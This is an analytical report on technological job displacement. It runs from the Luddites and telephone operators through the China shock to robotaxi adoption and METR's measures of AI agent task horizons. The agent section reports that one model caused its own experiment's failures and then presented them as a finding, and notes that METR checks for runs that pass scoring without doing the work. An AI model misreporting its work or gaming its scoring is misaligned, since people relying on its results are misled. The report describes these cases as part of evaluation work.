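Food prices are a rival explanation for the pause. Bad harvests and the war with France raised them, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, then kept them high. Allen suspects that these were incidental, because his model produces the pause without them. But that doesn't show that food prices had no effect, and Crafts's two measures of the wage differ entirely because of prices. Some of that difference comes from cheaper cotton exports rather than more expensive bread. Either price change could make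 workers poorer relative to output without any machine taking their jobs.

Some people also lost far more than national averages show. Crafts thinks it "misguided" to look to the Industrial Revolution for a traumatic shock from labour-saving machines, but calls the effect on some workers devastating. Between 1798 and 1846 the share of families in the lower middle class rose from 8.6% to 15.4% as the economy produced new kinds of work, but a fifty-year-old weaver was unlikely to get much of that work.

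### The telephone operators

Telephone operators in the United States lost their work to a machine even more abruptly than threshers did, but nothing like the Swing riots followed. In 1920 operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women, employing about 4% of young, white, American-born women who worked. AT&T, the telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a board. Dial telephones and mechanical exchanges let callers connect local calls themselves.

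Inventors had a working automatic telephone exchange by the early 1890s, but AT&T began to adopt the technology only in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones in 1930, 60% in 1940 and all of them in 1978. In any one city, however, the change was sudden for the switchboard operators. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the switchboard and connected the new equipment within minutes.

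In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages to work out when cities switched to dial telephones, then matched the dates to census records from 1910 to 1940. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after the switch. But later groups of young women were as likely to have a job as earlier ones. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food.

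Women who were already operators did worse. Most had changed their names on marrying, so Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through family trees their descendants had put online, and compared them with similar women from the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that hadn't switched. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Operators of all ages who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those they would otherwise have had, and were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying one. A government survey in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators and found 51 in work a year later, many on lower pay and after a spell of unemployment.

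High turnover, up to 40% a year according to company memos, limited the number of women who were hurt. At that rate, if all operators were equally likely to quit, only 36 out of 100 would still be there after two years, about the time a city took to prepare for the switch. But operators over 25 were the most likely to have stayed without the switch, and their employment fell the most. Losing the job hurt women who had hoped to make a career of it. The company did ask local businesses to help find work for displaced operators. Demand for office workers was also growing, and the switch came to one city at a time. Some operators had formed unions and gone on strike before 1920, but company-run unions replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s.

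Caprettini and Voth cite telephone operators as an example of a gradual change that affected a small part of the workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross think that local operators disappeared more abruptly than most occupations now at risk will. Both descriptions fit, because the change was gradual across the country but abrupt at each exchange.

### The China shock

The best evidence on fast, local job loss in recent times comes from trade. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports went from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. American furniture, clothing and electronics plants suddenly had a much cheaper competitor. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson called the result the "China shock". Automation can affect a town that depends on one plant in much the same way, although imports also take away the plant's sales.

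Trade with China eliminated about 1.5 million American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, according to early estimates by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that Planet Money reported. That was a quarter of the manufacturing jobs lost in those years, and many were in small and medium-sized towns. *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that wages and labour force participation stayed low in the affected areas for at least a decade, although economists had expected workers to move to other industries or places. The affected workers changed jobs more often and earned less over their lives.

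*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed local labour markets to 2019, nine years after the surge in imports had levelled off, and found no recovery in the share of people with jobs. Its abstract reports that 86% of the lost manufacturing employment became a loss in overall employment, so other work made up for very little of it. Even on generous assumptions about the benefits of cheap imports, many areas ended up with lower real incomes than they would have had without the surge.

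Later work with individual records explains how a place can recover when its workers don't. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that the number of jobs in these areas more than recovered after 2010, but young adults and immigrants took nearly all of the new jobs. They also found that few former factory workers moved into other industries, people became less likely to move away, and those who had been there at the start grew older without regaining what they had lost. Feigenbaum and Gross found the same split among telephone operators, where existing workers bore the losses while the next generation adjusted.

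Voting changed in US areas that competed with Chinese imports, though there were no riots comparable to Swing. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured how much each area's industries competed with these imports, counting only the import growth that came from China's rising capacity to export. People in areas with more competition watched more Fox News, and campaign donations there came increasingly from the far left and far right instead of the centre. In every election from 2010 to 2016, these areas were more likely to send a Republican, usually a conservative, to Congress. They also moved towards the Republican candidate for president.

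The effect was to make conservative Republicans more likely to win in majority-white counties and liberal Democrats more likely to win in majority-non-white counties. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both. The overall Republican vote share in congressional elections hardly changed, but the party gained seats because it gained votes in competitive districts, while the Democrats gained votes in places where one party was already safe.

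Autor and his co-authors call this evidence "strong though not definitive". The 2008 financial crisis could also explain the shift towards electing Republicans, which showed up from 2010. But the crisis hit the whole country, and the study compares areas that faced more Chinese competition with areas that faced less. Autor and his co-authors also cite research which found that financial crises polarise Congress only temporarily. If the result is right, the first clear shift in seats appeared about nine years after China joined the WTO, when most of the job losses had already happened.

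### Who has the power to resist

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues from this history that people decide whether to fight a technology by how it affects them during their own working lives, even if it may enrich society in the long run. A cropper who was forty in 1812 was too old to benefit from the rise in wages after 1850. Whether such people can stop a machine depends on their political power and on which side the government takes.

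For most of history, in Frey's account, the opponents of machines often won, because craft guilds had influence and rulers feared unemployed crowds. Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for the stocking frame because it would turn her knitters into beggars. By the time of the Luddites, the British government had come to support the machines, because manufacturers and merchants had gained influence and ministers worried about losing trade to other countries. The Luddites had no vote, so they lost. During much of the twentieth century, workers had votes and unions but mostly accepted new machines because their wages were rising.

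Crafts's figures weaken part of this argument. Frey used Allen's figures, in which output per worker grew 46% and wages grew 12%, a ratio of 3.8. Crafts gets a ratio of only 1.6 for 1770 to 1840. If he is right, British workers as a whole were not big losers. The argument would then have to rest on particular groups such as weavers and croppers, which it can, because they were the people who broke machines.

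The Swing riots don't fit Frey's argument as well. The courts passed 252 death sentences, and most farm labourers didn't get the vote until 1884, so by his reasoning the riots should have failed completely. Yet they appear to have discouraged the use of machines. The abstract of the 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article doesn't repeat this finding, which is a reason for caution, but it does cite one Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers on his hands that he set them to dig with spades instead of using a plough.

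Voters can also resist economic change through their elected representatives. Research that Autor and his co-authors cite found that members of Congress from areas exposed to Chinese competition gave more support to bills restricting trade, regardless of party. This fits Frey's argument about machines well, although the competition here came from imports.

### What the cases have in common

These episodes are famous because something went wrong in them, so they can't show how often displacement leads to unrest. Caprettini and Voth say that unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare so far. But we can compare the Swing riots and the China shock with the case of the telephone operators, and add what is known about the textile workers, to get a list of conditions to check in a current labour market.

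- **The loss is large for one place or trade.** Threshing was up to half of a labourer's winter income in whole districts, whereas removing the operators cost a city about 2% of young women's jobs. The figure to look for is the share of local earnings at risk, not the national unemployment rate.
- **Work disappears faster than people leave it.** A 40% turnover rate can absorb much of a sudden cut that would mean mass layoffs in an occupation where people stay for life, though it does little for the workers who meant to stay.
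- **There is no comparable work within reach.** Distance to a factory town mattered in 1830 and growth in office work mattered in the 1920s. Vacancies help only if displaced workers actually get them, which most former factory workers in the China-shock areas did not.
- **Living standards are already under pressure.** A poor harvest, a trade slump or a banking panic preceded the British outbreaks. Pay can also fall long before jobs do, as it did for the weavers.
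- **Peaceful remedies have failed or don't exist.** The croppers and weavers petitioned Parliament before they broke machines. Voth told the American Economic Association that unrest becomes much more likely when governments don't support the people who lose out. Where those people can vote, the first sign may be an election result and not a riot.

Unrest can break out before a machine is widely used. Lancashire weavers attacked power looms when these were about 1% of all looms, and Caprettini and Voth found a record of a threshing machine in only about 5% of parishes. Both points come before the steep part of an S-shaped adoption curve.

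## How fast are self-driving vehicles spreading?

Self-driving vehicles are at an even earlier stage than power looms were in 1812. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary and the largest American robotaxi operator, ran its cars for 3.9 million miles a week with no human driver (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). That was about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States. Ten years earlier, many people in the industry expected self-driving vehicles to be far more common by now.

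### Forecasts from the 2010s

| Forecast | What had happened by then |
|---|---|
| 2013, Carlos Ghosn of Nissan: several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold none |
| August 2016, Ford: a robotaxi with no steering wheel, in high volume, in 2021 | Ford had none in service, and closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| September 2016, John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none were, and Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
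| October 2016, Elon Musk of Tesla: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | The trip did not take place |
| March 2018, Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | In 2020 Waymo had a few hundred cars, most of them minivans |
| April 2019, Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none, and carried its first passengers in 2025 |

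The think tank RethinkX forecast in 2017 that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving them. It expected them to hit that share by 2030, but the forecast is already out of reach with four years left.

The forecasters did better on capability than on adoption. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, so forecasts that driverless taxis would exist by about 2020 were right. But the service covered only part of one metropolitan area. Waymo's 2018 plan also assumed that each car would make 50 trips a day. Its cars made about 18 a day in 2026, so even with all 20,000 Jaguars, Waymo would have provided little more than a third of the trips it planned.

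All six forecasts in the table came from companies that were selling cars, rides or shares, and people remember bold forecasts that failed better than cautious ones that came true. Chris Urmson, who ran the Google project that became Waymo, was more cautious in 2016. When asked, in effect, whether the technology was three years away or thirty, he said it was a bit of both, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads (Phoenix has both).

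### Waymo's growth

Waymo was providing 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (The Star, *Waymo’s robotaxis make 50,000 trips per week in the US*, 2024). Weekly rides passed 250,000 in April 2025 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*) and reached 500,000 in late March 2026. The company's target is one million a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo, *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth*, 2025).

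Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of a million trips a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November it was still reporting "more than half a million" trips a week nationally (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), so the official figure had barely changed in eight months. The real number has probably grown. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimates 550,000 to 700,000 from the growth in Waymo's fleet and mileage, and calls reaching a million by the end of the year "highly improbable".

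California publishes better data, because robotaxi companies must report their trips to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed the figures for the third quarter of 2026 and found that Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record for the state and 50% more than in September 2025.

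The quarter as a whole was weaker. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, after its cars drove into construction zones, and began gradually returning to them in late July. In July and August it provided only about 288,000 rides a week. September's record was just 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, while rides fell 3%. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that some cars may have been preparing to serve new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left cars in the wrong places.

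Empty miles require human labour as well as electricity. When a Waymo car can't handle a situation, staff at a remote centre help it. They helped 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help seems to depend on how far the cars drive rather than how many people they carry.

### What the growth rates imply for 2031

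National rides grew tenfold in the 22 months from May 2024 to March 2026. If growth is exponential, the doubling time is the length of the period multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the logarithm of the growth factor:

22 × ln 2 / ln 10 = 6.6 months

California's growth of 50% in a year gives a much longer time:

12 × ln 2 / ln 1.5 = 20.5 months

The table extends both rates for five years, starting from the 500,000 weekly rides of March 2026. It assumes each car gives about 130 rides a week, which is the March figure divided by the 3,871 vehicles that Waymo recalled after the May freeway incidents.

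| Growth rate | Doubling time | Rides a week in March 2031 | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, May 2024 to March 2026 | 6.6 months | 267 million | 2 million |
| California, September 2025 to September 2026 | 20.5 months | 3.8 million | 29,000 |

The two results differ by a factor of seventy. The larger is more than four times the entire American ride-hailing market of roughly 60 million trips a week. To reach it, Waymo would have to expand its fleet several hundredfold and persuade tens of millions of people to give up trips in cars they already own.

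The 6.6-month doubling time is also an average over a period when growth was already slowing. Rides grew from 50,000 to 250,000 in eleven months, a doubling time of less than five months. The next doubling, to 500,000, took eleven months. Even if rides had reached 700,000, the top of FutureSearch's range, by mid-November, the doubling time since March would be about 16 months.

California's growth rate is a better guide, but it could be too low because it leaves out expansion into new states, which has provided much of Waymo's growth. It could also be too high, since 50% a year is hard to sustain for five years, and California's growth between April and September was far slower than that.

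### What sets the pace once the software works

Waymo needs more cars to carry many more passengers. Judging by its recall filings, its fleet grew 16%, from 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 to 4,488 in November. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) mentions reports that Hyundai might supply another 50,000. That would be more than enough for the slower curve in the table, but only a fortieth of what the faster curve requires.

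Each new city also takes preparation. Waymo's staff first drive around it to build a detailed map, then test the cars with a specialist behind the wheel. The company then removes the specialist and carries its own employees before it admits the public. In California it needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run the cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August 2026 the commission approved an expansion across 18 counties, but Waymo said the rollout would be gradual.

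Expanding robotaxi service gets faster with practice. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five markets within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It now operates in 15 American cities, but weather still interrupts the service. Storms stopped it in the San Francisco Bay Area for about two days in late November, and Denver, where service opened in September, is about to have its first winter with the cars.

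Regulators can restrict self-driving services in many cities at once. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because some hadn't stayed stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

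Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, though a software update can also fix them all at once. If a human taxi driver ignores a closed lane, police can take that driver off the road without stopping other taxis. The worst case so far involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

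Waymo's overall safety record is much better than its freeway record would suggest. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's claim that, in 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The gap in injuries is large, but Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result for deaths alone is still uncertain because American drivers would cause only three or four fatal crashes in that distance. Waymo also has to report every collision in California to the state, however minor, and its latest figures show the lowest rate per mile in seven quarters. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people will want robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. If so, being somewhat safer won't be enough to prevent the next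 ban.

Growth also costs money. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *The Alphabet division that houses Waymo brought in $372 million last quarter*). A year earlier it had lost $1.43 billion. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is smaller by an unknown amount. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Even if Waymo accounted for the whole loss, that $21 billion would last about two and a half years at the current rate. Waymo can afford to keep expanding for now, but it depends on investors who believe that a larger fleet will eventually make a profit.

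The slowest part of the transition will be replacing cars that people own. The average car or light truck on American roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to the data company S&P Global Mobility. Americans have nearly 290 million of these vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle starting tomorrow could drive itself and replaced one that couldn't, it would take nine years to convert half the fleet. In practice, Tesla still sells its system to private owners as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which requires them to watch the road.

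Robotaxis can avoid some of that delay because each one does the work of several private cars. In the second quarter, a Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week. If about 59% of those miles had a passenger, as in California, that comes to about 31,000 passenger-carrying miles a year, nearly three times what an average American vehicle drives. But providing 1% of the country's vehicle miles would still take about a million robotaxis.

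### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla's robotaxi service is growing faster than Waymo's, but from a much lower base. It began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that its cars had driven a total of 380,000 miles without anyone supervising from inside by late July 2026, and more than a million by 3 September. In their best week in October, the cars drove 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring.

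Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, against Waymo's 406,000, and Musk then declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest." Lambert points out that this comparison covered only one city and set Tesla's best week against Waymo's average from several months earlier. Tesla has since announced 10 million autonomous miles in total, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include miles with a supervisor. A crowd-sourced tracker puts Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 cars. At the October mileage, each would drive about 430 driverless miles a week, less than half of Waymo's figure, so many of the cars were probably idle or still supervised.

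Tesla could add robotaxis far faster than Waymo has if its software becomes good enough to run unsupervised in most places. It already builds more than a million vehicles a year, so the number of cars is unlikely to hold it back. But Musk forecast a million robotaxis for 2020, and that number is now a target in his pay package. His record is a reason not to count on rapid growth until it happens.

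China's largest operator is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter of 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* ("Baidu's third-quarter results") (Yang, 2026). That is about 1.6 million miles a week, or two fifths of Waymo's weekly distance in the spring. The total may include test drives with staff aboard. By October, Apollo Go was operating or testing in 30 cities, including Dubai, London and Hong Kong. A smaller rival, Pony.ai, had 1,159 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

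Many Chinese companies spread some of the cost by supplying the driving system and leaving carmakers, ride-hailing platforms or local fleet companies to buy and run the vehicles, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). The same article cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035. That would be a large industry, but there would still be only about one robotaxi for every 350 cars now on Chinese roads.

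### Driverless trucks

Trucks should be easier to automate than cars in some ways, because a long-distance truck spends most of its day on motorways, with no pedestrians and few junctions. The savings are also large. American rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel per shift, so a lone driver needs two days for a 1,000-mile trip that takes about 16 hours of driving. A driverless truck could do it without a break. But a loaded truck can weigh 36 tonnes and needs far more room to stop than a car, so the software has to recognise hazards from much farther away.

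Driverless trucks are well behind robotaxis. Aurora, which Urmson now runs, planned to start driverless deliveries by the end of 2023 but didn't begin until the spring of 2025, between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer, who didn't drive, back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks. By January 2026 Aurora's trucks had covered about 250,000 miles without a human driving them. A long-distance trucker drives roughly 100,000 miles a year, so the whole service had driven about as far in nine months as three or four truckers would. Aurora aimed to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, compared with about three million heavy trucks in the United States.

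Its main competitor, Kodiak, started on private roads in the oilfields of West Texas, where there is little traffic and fewer rules apply. Its trucks haul sand there for a customer that ordered 100 of its driving systems. On public roads, companies have to deal with regulations written for human drivers. When a truck breaks down, for example, federal rules require the driver to get out and place warning triangles on the road. Aurora had to ask for permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Some state legislators want to require a human in every heavy truck.

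### Forecasts for 2030

Self-driving vehicles made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, several hundred specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2030. Oh reports that JPMorgan analysts expect Waymo alone to have 7% of the market by 2030 and say this estimate could be conservative.

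To compare these forecasts with the growth rates above, we can convert them to weekly rides. Waymo was providing about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, so if that was 0.27% of the market, the whole market was nearly 60 million rides a week. If the market stays that size, a 20% share would be between 11 and 12 million. To reach that from about 600,000 a week now, self-driving rides would have to double roughly once a year until 2030. Waymo grew that fast between April 2025 and March 2026, but probably hasn't since. JPMorgan's forecast of 7% would be about 4 million rides a week, which requires doubling every 18 months, close to California's recent pace.

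The panel's forecast is therefore optimistic but possible, particularly if Tesla succeeds. JPMorgan's forecast requires only a modest improvement on what Waymo has done this year.

Most people could still be driving under either forecast. Sixty million ride-hailing trips a week is about nine a year for each American, out of about 700 trips of all kinds. A fifth of the ride-hailing market would be well under 1% of all trips. Self-driving vehicles could therefore provide most taxi rides in several large cities by 2030 and still account for less than 1% of American trips.

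### Driving jobs

About 4.6 million Americans drive for a living, or around 3% of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers, 1.5 million delivery drivers in lighter vehicles, half a million bus drivers, and just over 400,000 taxi, shuttle and limousine drivers. The last figure leaves out many people who drive part-time for Uber or Lyft.

Far fewer of these jobs are at risk soon. Delivery drivers also carry parcels to the door, and many truckers load, secure and inspect their cargo or drive through crowded streets. In *Driverless?* (2018), the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that self-driving trucks threatened about 294,000 long-distance jobs, about one in eight heavy-truck jobs, because companies would automate motorway driving first and still need people at each end. Turnover at large long-distance carriers has often been around 90% a year,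 but many of those drivers move to another trucking company, so turnover would do much less to absorb a sudden job cut than if they were leaving the occupation.

Robotaxis have replaced little work so far. If a full-time ride-hailing driver makes two trips an hour for forty hours a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides are the work of about 6,000 drivers. If the expert panel is right about 2030, robotaxis would do the work of more than 140,000 full-time drivers that year, or of a larger number of actual drivers, since many work part-time. Some of the rides will be trips that nobody would have made in an ordinary taxi, so they won't replace any driver's work.

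The effects are concentrated in a few places. In September 2026, more than half of Waymo's cars were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to fleet figures in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, based on data from the analytics company Gridwise. This before-and-after comparison can't separate Waymo's effect from other changes in the city. But if robotaxis are the cause, drivers there are losing income while self-driving cars still provide only about 1% of the country's ride-hailing trips.

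## How fast are AI agents improving, and how fast are workplaces taking them up?

Agents are improving much faster than workplaces are taking them up. In software tests, the length of task that the best agents can complete doubles about every four months, and by late 2026 it had reached roughly a working week. Over the two years to spring 2026, the share of employed Americans who used generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) for their job rose from 33% to 45%. That share includes people who only ask a chatbot the occasional question. When the research group Epoch AI gave the best models work its own staff do, none met the standard it sets for employees.

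### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this metric.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. For tasks without reliable timings, it mostly uses experts' estimates. Each AI model gets software tools and six attempts at every task. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check for runs in which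 the model passed the scoring without doing the work.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. It belongs to the same family as the adoption curve, but it falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon only 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). An 80% chance requires (t/h)^b to equal 1/4, so

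b = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 0.81

That value puts GPT-5's 90% horizon at about 9 minutes. So an employer who needs the work to be right nine times out of ten can expect it to handle only much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

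### How fast the horizon is growing

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about figures METR published in January 2026, put the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for succeeding) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing power.

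So far the horizon has grown faster than expected. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, expected about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than 40. METR's estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours, and in early March Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast looked much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon from little more than a year earlier.

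The 80% horizon is much shorter. It rose from about an hour and a half to just over three hours in spring 2026. If it has kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about ten hours by late November. Other estimates are higher. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September, but METR did not measure this figure, which is extrapolated from scores on other benchmarks.

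### How far to trust the figures

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model and often had to guess how long the hardest ones take people. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

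The human timings are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in these timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. They rose by 28% to 47% after an adjustment for people who had tried a task and failed. A consistent error in the timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, though that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. It would be more serious if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because this could distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

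METR (2026) found in its own checks that capping task length at eight hours lowered the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%, and that its published 80% horizons were perhaps a fifth too low.

Increasing task length by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that a half-hour task was barely harder for them than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth on METR's chart easier to achieve, but not the growth since GPT-5, because GPT-5's time horizon was already past the easier range.

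### How agents do on real work

A program can check the answers to most of METR's long tasks. AI companies can also train models more easily on such tasks, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell immediately whether the model succeeded. For its November update, METR also set tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers had models design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

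Epoch AI scored models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person would have had to reject or revise every output, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the 65% doesn't measure how much of the work they could do.

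In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures, which its own mistake had caused, as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a designer at Epoch made a simple one.

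In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard, although those two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. However, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and its staff have now partly automated that step. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, so its results may not carry over to an insurance office or a law firm.

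The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a wider range of work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 managed 1.7%. Agents have improved a great deal since, but these results can still be compared with METR's because both tests included GPT-5. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than about 11 hours. On METR's curve, GPT-5 should have completed roughly a fifth of 11-hour tasks, so the curve was far too optimistic about freelance work.

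AI companies have begun to publish similar data about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's staff use coding agents. Drawing on it, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks related to inference, which means running a trained model.

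Naam uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. The internal figures imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because 26.7 hours is the horizon of the best model from any company. The extrapolated horizons for OpenAI's and Google's own models are 33 and 41 times their internal figures.

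Even those ratios may exaggerate the gap. Real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as set, such as fixing a fault that turns out to be in someone else's system. If one task in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. Impossible tasks distort the 50% threshold less. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's 50% figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. The horizon on real work is therefore still more than ten times shorter than on METR's tests.

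### Why finishing a task is different from doing a job

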